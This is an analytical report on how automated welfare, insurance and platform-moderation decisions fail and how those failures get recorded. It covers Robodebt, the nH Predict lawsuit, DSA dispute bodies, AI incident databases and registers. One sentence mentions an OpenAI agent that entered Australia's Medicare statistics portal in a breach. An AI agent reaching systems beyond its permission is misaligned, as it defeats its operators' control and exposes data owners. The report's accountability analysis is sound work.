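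The royal commission reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. SBS reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, advised against a compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. The victims pursued compensation through the courts instead. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval, to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the royal commission.

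Several of the commission's recommendations were meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Two years after the report, the welfare group ACOSS complained in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that some had still not been implemented.

A simple rule might have ended the scheme in 2017: an agency that loses on a ground that applies to other people's cases must either appeal within a fixed time or stop making decisions of that kind. The agency could keep one tribunal member's mistake from halting a national programme by appealing. The appeal would be public, and a higher tribunal would settle the question for everyone.

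### Four million refusals, few appeals

Robodebt's victims shared a complaint that a court could settle in a single case. Most patients who are refused medical care don't appeal, and those who do usually have to argue about their own condition.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, covers more than 30 million Americans. Its insurers require advance approval for many expensive treatments. The newest figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decisions in 80.7% of the appeals. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million refusals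 left unchallenged.

These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved. They also don't show which treatments insurers refuse most, because insurers report only totals for each contract. CMS is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

The 80% reversal rate covers only the refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't show that insurers get four out of five of all refusals wrong. Suppose people appeal 115 of 1,000 refusals and the insurer reverses 92 of those appealed, a round 80%. If people had appealed the other 885 too, the insurer might have reversed none of them or all of them, so the total number of reversals could be anywhere from 92 to 977.

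In general, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and the insurer reverses a share *r* of those appeals, the share it would reverse if everyone appealed lies between

*a* · *r* and *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*)

The range for Medicare Advantage is 9% to 98%. For Kaiser's plans, where people appealed only 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, the range is 1% to 99%.

Comparisons between insurers have the same problem. In traditional Medicare, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, compared with 80.7% in Medicare Advantage. The share of all traditional Medicare refusals that were wrong could still be anywhere from 2% to 95%, which overlaps almost entirely with the range for Medicare Advantage. The lower success rate may mean that traditional Medicare's reviewers make fewer mistakes, or that its patients appeal weaker cases.

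### Who appeals, and with what evidence

Appealed refusals are not a random sample of all refusals. A busy doctor will probably appeal only the refusals she thinks are plainly wrong. If this were the only effect, unappealed refusals would be sounder than appealed ones, and the true share would be well below 80%. But some people don't appeal because they are too ill, don't understand the letter or can't find anyone to help them, and their cases may be as strong as those that are appealed. The two rates don't show which effect is larger.

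A reversal also doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a required document. In that case, the refusal and the reversal were each right on the file available at the time, though the patient still had to wait. A reviewer may also uphold a refusal that was wrong. Even the 9% is therefore a minimum for reversals, not for errors.

The way to narrow the range is to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose independent doctors examine 400 of them and would reverse 120, or 30%. If *s* is that share, the estimate for all refusals is

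*a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *s* = 0.092 + 0.885 × 0.30 ≈ 36%

With a sample of 400, the 30% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the share for all refusals would probably lie between 32% and 40%, a range of 8 points instead of 89. At half an hour per file, the review would take doctors 200 hours, which is feasible for an insurer that refuses hundreds of thousands of requests.

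The doctors should read each file twice, first with only what the insurer had at the time and then with any missing documents. If they would reverse 50 of the 120 on the first reading and the other 70 only on the second, the insurer needs better judgement for the 50 and a clearer request form for the 70.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The mistake of reading a reversal rate as an error rate appears in the best-known lawsuit over Medicare Advantage refusals. Patients and their families filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, the care-prediction software of UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth.

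According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of a doctor's judgement. They say UnitedHealth knows that the software has "a 90% error rate" and relies on only about 0.2% of patients appealing.

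Neither number is well supported. The 0.2% comes from a KFF report on plans sold in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces in 2021, a different kind of insurance with mostly younger customers. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage in 2024 is nearly 60 times as high. The 90% is the share of refusals that the plaintiffs believe patients overturn on appeal. They plead it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they expect to prove later.

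Even if both numbers were correct, they would not give an error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, which leaves 99,800 untested. The share that would be overturned if everyone appealed could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%. A successful appeal is also weak evidence about the software's accuracy. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, whereas the question on appeal is whether Medicare rules cover more care. The estimate could be accurate for similar patients even when this patient needs longer.

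The plaintiffs' histories are more persuasive than their statistics. Glennette Kell damaged an artery in her leg in August 2023, and surgeons immobilised the leg with a metal frame. Her doctor referred her to a nursing facility for about three months. After two weeks, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. She appealed to an outside review organisation, which ruled in her favour on 27 September. UnitedHealth had sent her a second refusal the day before, and it sent a third on 5 October. She appealed again, and the same organisation ruled against her. By her account, she still could not walk, and she paid about $10,000 to stay. When she needed nursing care again in November, she went home without it because she expected another refusal.

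The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instructs staff to issue a new refusal after every successful appeal, until the patient gives up. A patient's need for nursing can end at any time and the insurer must be able to reassess it, so a new refusal is not improper in itself. But if each successful appeal extends coverage by only a few days, a patient too ill to keep appealing will lose coverage even if every refusal is wrong.

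If her account is correct, Darlene Buckner won her appeal in a day but was still harmed by the wait. UnitedHealth refused her nursing care after open-heart surgery, so she went home on 16 November 2023. Her appeal succeeded the next day, but she then needed a new referral and did not enter the facility until 21 November. Eight days later she was back in hospital with complications.

### UnitedHealth's reply and the court's orders

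UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the software as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, may approve more care but may not refuse it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 company doctors, who decide under Medicare's criteria without relying on the prediction.

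If this is accurate, the plaintiffs' main allegation fails. But according to the same document, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay. The coordinator has the final say over those dates. A prediction could still increase refusals without any doctor seeing it, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier opportunity to stop paying. Testing this would require comparing review dates and refusals for similar patients with different predictions.

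In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue that depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs don't have to prove a 90% error rate to win, because UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if the program was accurate.

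The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, settled what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over.

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies for deciding nursing-facility claims, back to January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it does not use nH Predict |
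| Performance and disciplinary records of staff who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The court deferred deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cited a US Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is a reason to demand the documents, but it doesn't isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth's staff took over the reviews at the same time. The policies from before 2019 should help separate the two effects.

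In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group still denies the allegations. One of its defences is that patients who did not complete the appeals process cannot sue. That process has five levels, and the complaint quotes a hospital executive who says it can last two and a half years. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth pays or stops contesting the few claims that reach a judge at the fourth level, so that none reaches the fifth. UnitedHealth also denies this. If this were true, UnitedHealth would be giving up individual cases to protect its general practice, roughly as Australia's welfare department did when it left tribunal rulings unchallenged.

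Another defence is the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't refund part of a price that a regulator has approved. It matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they objected that UnitedHealth raised this defence more than a year too late.

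The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027, four years after the first complaint. Gene Lokken, who was 91 when UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care, died before the case began. Since the amended complaint of April 2024, estates have replaced three more plaintiffs.

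### Suspended accounts and missing evidence

Online platforms make far more decisions than insurers, many of them automatically. According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These decisions include removing posts, reducing visibility and suspending accounts, and the total does not separate decisions made by software from those made by people.

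Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. One such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. In its first ten months, to August 2025, the centre received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 fell within its remit, and made over 1,500 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). More than three-quarters of those decisions went against the platform.

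That reversal rate is also misleading because it includes default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that only about a third of the reversals came after the centre had looked at the content and disagreed with the platform. The rest were defaults. If 1,500 decisions included about 1,140 reversals, some 760 of those were defaults. The centre would have examined the content in the remaining 740 cases and reversed about 380, or roughly half, which is still a lot but well below three-quarters.

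The problem had grown by the next report. In the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, according to Euronews (2026), and it issued more than 7,000 default decisions. Courthouse News reports that it had enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 account suspensions. This period overlaps with the earlier report by five months, so the totals can't be added together. In Ireland most eligible disputes were about suspensions, and most of those suspension disputes ended in default decisions, according to RTÉ.

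Appeals Centre Europe describes the platforms as "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of suspension cases. Platforms may sometimes be unable to provide it, because they have deleted it or because they can't freely pass child-abuse images to an outside reviewer. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain thousands of cases, and the centre's figures don't distinguish inability from unwillingness.

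The centre did get the evidence when users complained that a platform had left hate speech online after they reported it. It reviewed 1,400 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. An outside reviewer can usually see a post that is still online, but only the platform can show what a suspended user posted. As with the insurers, the 70% applies to the cases people chose to bring, not to everything the platforms leave up.

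A suspended user who wins by default often gains very little. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to engage with dispute bodies in good faith but doesn't make the bodies' decisions binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence, lose the case and keep the account closed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges weekly messages from frustrated users who feel the process has let them down.

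Legislators could make default decisions binding, so that a platform that sends no evidence has to restore the account. This would give platforms a strong reason to send it. But fraudsters might also appeal, hoping that the platform would miss the deadline, and some might get their accounts back. A narrower rule could require the platform to give the user a copy of her photos, messages and contacts after a default, which would spare her much of the harm without letting her post again.

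## Where failures are recorded today

Appeals Centre Europe publishes how many disputes it decides by default, so anyone can see how often platforms send it no evidence. Few benefit agencies or insurers publish anything comparable. Researchers have to search incident databases, reports to regulators and government registers to find out how often agencies stop payments without legal power or leave appeals unread.

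The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best-known database, the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,000 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD runs the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which collects cases from the news. Its paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 standard criteria that governments could use for incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the definitions and forms used by several of these schemes and found little consistency.

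| Source | What triggers an entry | Who writes it | Who checks it | Fields for authorisation, audit and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | Members of the public and editors | Editors | None among the core fields |
| AIM | News coverage | Software | No named person | None |
| OECD common framework | Someone's choice to report, or a national rule | Anyone, including the person affected | Whichever authority adopts it | None; one answer option is "failure to comply with legal frameworks" |
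| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident | The vendor, sometimes the operator | A national supervisory authority | None in the questions that Sidhu and colleagues describe |
| Canada's register | A department develops or uses an AI system | The department | Mainly the department | None |
| Dutch register | A public body uses an algorithm | The public body | Mainly the public body | Legal basis, impact assessments, human intervention |
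| UK register | A department uses an algorithmic tool that affects the public | The department | Mainly the department | Impact assessments, human review, appeals |

### Failures without a headline

Most database entries begin with a harm that somebody noticed and a journalist reported. AIAAIC, another collection of AI incidents and controversies, even defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". (The Digital Services Act's database works differently, because platforms file their moderation decisions whether or not anyone complains.)

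Databases that rely on press reports can miss failures like Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations. The cancellations became unlawful in April 2022, when an amendment took effect, but a job seeker lost the same money before and after, so a journalist would have seen no story. DEWR, the department responsible, paused the cancellations in July 2024 without announcing it, so such a database would probably have had nothing to record until that November. An unread appeal leaves even less to report, because the person who sent it has no refusal to show anyone.

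Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are so widely spread that vendors and operators may not detect them, and these come to light only if affected people report them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a cloud customer knows when the service has stopped, whereas Ms Adler can't tell from her letter that the specification left out the officer and the fourteen days. She would complain about the wrong job in her file, and an editor would probably classify her case as a data error.

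Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents are compulsory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. An optional question covers how autonomous the system was. For the Australian cancellations, a careful submitter could choose "human-in-the-loop", since an officer ruled on every excuse, and the case would then look better supervised than it was. Perset and colleagues chose their criteria from 88 that they found in four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database, AIM and a portal for product recalls. There was no obvious way for a question missing from all four to be included, and a product recall portal has little reason to cover appeals.

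A submitter can still describe a missing appeal in the free text, but researchers can't easily search for such cases or count them. AIM's entry *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* explains that the suspensions lacked human oversight and that drivers had no way to appeal. Its labels cover only the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, so someone filtering AIM for cases without an appeal would not find it. Software wrote the summary, so anyone citing it should check each fact against the regulator's decision. The entry is based on news of that decision, which concerned suspensions between 2020 and 2022, so AIM recorded the failure after the regulator had already established it.

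Counting entries is also a poor way to measure how common failures are. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If the Australian case is one incident, its 985 cancellations add one entry to the count, the same as the Air Canada chatbot's one wrong answer about a fare.

Incident databases could have compulsory fields for the operator's legal power and the appeal route. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of AI agent failures that has such fields for how the agent failed, which its editors mark as missing when the sources don't support an answer. Marking the legal power or appeal route as missing would be useful because it would show that nobody had yet checked. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly suggests recording whether anyone audited the system before its operator began using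 it.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, although the duty probably won't bind anyone before December 2027. Vendors must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries.

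A serious incident includes a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". This could cover Ms Adler's suspension, because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity would qualify. The draft lists a wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, but a single refusal would presumably be too small to report. The draft doesn't specify whether 600 suspensions in one city would be enough.

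The Commission reasonably wants to avoid flooding authorities with reports that need no action, but safeguard failures often consist of many small losses that each look like an ordinary mistake.

The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. If an officer approves a suspension every 24 seconds, the vendor could blame the officer. An authority could answer that such haste was foreseeable, and the draft covers foreseeable misuse.

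An operator that identifies a serious incident must tell the vendor and the authorities at once. Under the draft, this means within 24 hours. The vendor must file the full report unless the operator can't reach it. The vendor knows its own software but usually sees little of the operator's appeals, and the operator can only report what it recognises as an incident. DEWR believed for more than a year that its cancellations were lawful, so a deadline that starts when the operator becomes aware of an incident would not have started during that time.

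Article 73 would help more after a report. The vendor must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The European Commission counts changes to log files as such alterations.

American reporting laws have so far focused on much larger dangers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal injured nobody, so its breach would probably not have qualified.

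*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a much wider trigger for Article 73, "any unwanted harm to legal rights". That would cover Ms Adler's case, but also nearly every other mistaken refusal in Europe. A narrower trigger would suit safeguard failures better. An operator would have to report when a tribunal, an auditor or its own lawyers conclude that a whole class of decisions lacked a legal basis. Under that rule, DEWR could not have chosen when to report and would have had to do so by about March 2024, when it received draft legal advice.

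### Registers that a person cannot use

Public registers don't depend on news coverage, because they list systems whether or not anyone has complained about them. Canada's federal government published its first register in November 2025, listing 409 AI systems from 42 of its more than 200 departments and agencies.

Das, Tessono and colleagues read every entry in the register for *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The register's fields cover each system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data, results and developer. The researchers found much less about the staff who work with the systems, such as their training or how they handle uncertain results. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, draws on 28 collections of personal data to flag travellers and goods, but the register contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag. About 86% of the systems are for government employees,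 but that figure can mislead because other people may bear the consequences, as travellers do when border officers use a system.

The register may also omit important systems. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook in it, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa applications. The register may list the tool under another name, but a refused applicant searching for "Chinook" would not find it.

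The study concludes that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". This fairly describes what an affected person can do with the register, which the government introduced partly to help departments avoid duplicating work. However, the study examined only the entries, and an entry that doesn't mention training isn't evidence that staff are untrained.

The Dutch and British registers have better questions, as the table shows, but a department answers them by describing how the system is supposed to work. In 2022 DEWR would have named section 42AF(2) as the legal basis for its cancellations and believed this was correct. A published answer could still have helped, because a welfare lawyer who knew that Parliament had amended that section could have read "the system cancels the payment automatically" and asked who was exercising the new discretion.

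Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, suggest four questions for any rule or plan about AI: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision. A register may record who is affected and what harm is tracked, yet give the person no way to complain or have the decision corrected.

They applied the questions to North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 31 state documents, along with reports from 18 other states. North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people the systems may affect. But the policy that requires the notice also states that it creates no enforceable rights. If an agency never told Ms Adler about its model, it would have broken its duty, but she could not use the policy to make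 it comply.

She could still appeal a benefit decision through North Carolina's ordinary process, which runs from a county hearing to judicial review. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people who don't know software was involved have little reason to ask about it. The study interviewed no residents, so it shows which routes exist on paper but not how well they work.

Federal policy followed a similar course. Agencies have had to list their AI systems since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added a duty to notify people, and its 2025 replacement removed that duty but kept the inventories and the right to appeal. Existing offices can keep an inventory as part of their routine work, but a complaint process that can change decisions needs new staff and a legal basis. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that legislators could see the inventories and conclude that someone has already dealt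 with AI. They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it has happened.

### Investigations with the power to compel

None of the databases can force an operator to hand over a document. The best-documented cases come from institutions that can.

| Institution | Power to obtain evidence | Example | From start of the practice to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Can require officials to produce documents and answer questions | Australia's unlawful cancellations | 3 years (2022–2025) |
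| Royal commission | Can summon witnesses and documents; refusal is a crime | Robodebt | 8 years (2015–2023) |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and sworn answers within its field | Rite Aid's facial recognition | 11 years (2012–2023) |
| Court | Can order the parties to disclose documents relevant to the claim | Horizon | 20 years (1999–2019) |

*Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications*, by MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, collects examples of AI systems that put people's rights at risk. One comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, whose facial recognition software produced false matches, and innocent shoppers were accused of theft. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, banned the company from using facial recognition for five years.

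Most of the years in the table passed before anyone with these powers began investigating. The Robodebt commission reported within a year of its appointment, and the Ombudsman published his first report within a year of DEWR's briefing. Earlier warning would therefore save more time than faster investigations.

These institutions also examine few cases, and they don't select them at random. Australia appointed the Robodebt commission only after a change of government, and both the commission and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. A court can hear a case only if someone is willing to sue, and MacLaren and colleagues stress the cost, expertise and burden involved. One citizen, with help from the human rights organisation Liberty, challenged the South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which may have scanned 500,000 faces. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal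 ruled in 2020 that the use was unlawful. Disclosure is slow even for people who have lawyers. The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict waited 28 months from their first complaint for the order that settled which documents they would see.

### Mandatory or confidential reports

Earlier warning has to come from people inside the operator or vendor. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds general support for incident reporting but conflicting proposals for how to design it. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

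The main objection to a mandatory scheme is that fear of liability discourages honest reporting. An operator that reports an unlawful practice gives its victims' lawyers their first piece of evidence, so it has a reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to publish them, even though the law required it.

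Aviation is the usual model for confidential failure reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and has no power over anyone's licence. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to separate investigators. AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

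The aviation precedent only partly fits benefit decisions. After a near miss, the passengers are unharmed and nobody needs to know which flight it was. But the 964 Australians who lost their payments unlawfully had to learn of it before they could claim the money back. Removing names also protects a pilot much better than an agency, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while Services Australia is the only agency of its kind in the country.

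Legislators could divide reporting as aviation does. An operator that knew its decisions had unlawfully harmed people would have to report the harm and tell those affected. Reports of near misses could stay confidential, and prompt reporting could protect the operator from fines but not from claims for compensation. Some operators would still keep quiet, because compensation would often cost them more than the fine.

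Agencies would take a greater risk by staying silent about a failure if individual staff could report it confidentially. Australian officials can already disclose wrongdoing to the Ombudsman, but a programmer who finds a bug, as DEWR's IT staff did, probably doesn't think of it as wrongdoing. Pilots report to NASA because its scheme covers mistakes.

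## What a rigorous record of a failure contains

A programmer who reports a bug in confidence and an agency that must tell people it stopped their payments unlawfully may both need two kinds of document. A decision record covers one decision, such as the suspension of Ms Adler's housing allowance. A failure record covers the breakdown of a safeguard, which may have affected one person or several thousand. An investigator can rarely write a good failure record without decent decision records.

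### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, starts with four things a reader might want to do with a recorded decision: explain it, bound it (know how far anyone may rely on it), re-derive it from the same material, or challenge it. He tests each of his ten questions by supposing that a record answers the other nine and omits that one. The question stays on the list if the reader can then no longer do one of the four things.

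| Question | Needed to | Answer in Ms Adler's case |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The vendor's model flagged unreported earnings |
| Why did the matter need deciding? | Explain, bound | She had reported part-time wages, but a payroll record showed a full-time job |
| On what material? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | One payroll record, matched by name and date of birth |
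| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The software; no officer opened the file |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Suspend at 80 or above; she scored 86 |
| What is the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four | Allowance suspended from the first of the month, with no end date |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound | That she did the job or hid it |
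| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | The payroll record is about her |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | Yes, with the stored payroll record and the same model version |
| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenge | With the agency's review officer, for instance because the job is someone else's |

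A reader could answer about half of these questions from a log of the inputs, model version, threshold and output. Logs rarely record what a decision does not establish, even though people often read too much into decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software treat an unreturned questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. If officials had been required to write down what an unreturned questionnaire does not establish, they would probably have listed fraud.

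One good decision record can expose a failed safeguard. Truthful answers about who decided and under which rule would also embarrass the housing agency, because the law requires an officer and a fourteen-day wait, and the record would show neither.

Brandes thinks an ordinary log entry is enough when nothing was in doubt, as when the agency pays an allowance on the usual day. He also admits that his list rests on argument alone. He has not tested whether readers who get the ten answers understand or challenge decisions any better, and he wrote the questions with a record format of his own in mind.

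### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

An officer can fill in all ten answers and still produce a useless record. Brandes separates four properties that people tend to confuse.

Conformance means that the record has the right form, with every field filled in and no contradictory dates. Software can check this. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. "Contact the responsible department" fills the field for how to challenge a decision, but it could apply to any of the agency's decisions. Fidelity means that the record is true, so the officer it names did make the decision, and on the grounds it gives. Checking this takes evidence from outside the record. The merits concern whether the decision itself was right.

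Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true. The decision may still be wrong, but the record helps a reviewer find the mistake. In one of his invented cases, a rule classes a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as important if researchers made it after enrolment began. The system wrongly applies the rule to a change made before the trial started. A reader who repeats the steps with the dates in the record gets a different result and knows where to send an objection.

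He also tested how much software can check. He wrote three synthetic records, about a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish a photograph, and the clinical trial. He then made 164 defective versions of them, each with one fault, and ran these through schema validation, which automatically tests whether a file has the required parts in the required format. Validation rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, in which he had blanked an answer, removed a field needed for that subject, or made two parts of the record inconsistent.

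His stricter checks caught every fault, but he designed the checks and the faults together, so this was bound to happen. Schema validation caught 51 of the 164 faults, but that share depends on how many faults of each kind he chose to make, so it can't be used as a detection rate for real records. Better evidence comes from a single record that schema validation accepted even though all 19 answer fields were blank, which proves that a formally valid record can contain no answers.

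In the other example, one annotator and a model had disagreed with the dataset label, and Brandes falsified the record to make the decision look unanimous. The false record passed every check and reads well. Only a comparison with the annotation platform's own log would reveal the change. Zhao and colleagues proved that an AI agent's own log can't show that it is complete, and the reason is much the same.

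### What platforms write in their statements of reasons

The largest collection of real decision records comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons and file a copy without personal data in a public database. By November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion copies. Brandes compared its 35-field format with his ten questions.

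| How far the format can answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| In full | The material, the decider, the rule, the result |
| In part | The claim; what the result does not establish (only a yes-or-no field on whether the content is illegal) |
| Not at all | Why the matter needed deciding; what must stay true; whether someone can repeat the decision; how to challenge it |

The public database has no field for the appeal route. This omission is less serious than it looks, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to include the route in the statement they send to the user. But a researcher can't tell from the database whether a platform explained the route properly, or at all.

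The format shows only what platforms could write, so Brandes also read 25 real statements from 25 platforms, picked in random order. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. The remaining statement passed on both readings because it named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Another platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. A third explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the upload would work. Only two of the 25 statements touched on any of the four questions that the format leaves out, and none named a way to challenge the decision.

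A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no second person coded them independently. Nearly all the statements come from one day, and the sample gives a small marketplace the same weight as Pinterest. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of the 4.7 billion statements are empty. It does show that making a field compulsory guarantees only that it gets filled in. Brandes had expected most of the statements to explain how the rule applied, so the result at least went against his prediction.

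### Where one failure ends and the next begins

To turn decision records into a failure record, somebody first has to decide which decisions belong together. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed rule for this.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a news article or court filing as evidence about an event, and to add a later lawsuit over the same event to the existing entry instead of creating a new one. This prevents double counting, but it works best when the event has a clear date, as a crash does. It works less well for failures like Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, which went on for more than two years.

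For safeguard failures, it is more useful to group decisions by fault, with one record for all the decisions in which the same safeguard failed in the same way. The 985 cancellations in which no officer considered whether to cancel therefore belong in one record. Another 45 cancellations belong in a second, because they were made under a different section of the Act and the Secretary paused them later. The coding errors that kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone need a third. The three records should refer to one another because the same department ran the same software in every case.

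Human rights investigators have long had to record many separate harms while the parties dispute the facts. *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets rules for counting people killed or injured in conflicts. Recorders must define who counts as a casualty, collect a minimum set of facts about each incident, apply a stated standard of proof, and publish their method and its weaknesses with the figures. A record of a benefit agency's failures should be able to meet the same requirements, because an agency is easier to investigate than a conflict.

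### The fields of a failure record

| Field | What to enter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The software, model and rules in use, and the law as it then stood | A test of today's system may say nothing about last year's decisions |
| Chain of authority | Who held the legal power, who delegated it, who wrote the rules, who built and ran the software | Vendor and operator can otherwise each point at the other |
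| Safeguard | What it should have done, with the legal source, and separately what it did | "A person checked every case" can be true and irrelevant |
| Numbers | Decisions made, people affected, notified, appeals, reversals | One person's complaint doesn't show the scale |
| Dates | Onset, detection, pause, remedy | They show how long each party waited |
| Operator's answer | Its account of what happened, why, and what it has done | The operator may know something that explains the facts |
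| Limits | What the record does not establish, and which documents are missing | Readers will otherwise assume too much |
| Corrections | Every change, with its date and reason | Someone may already have relied on the old text |

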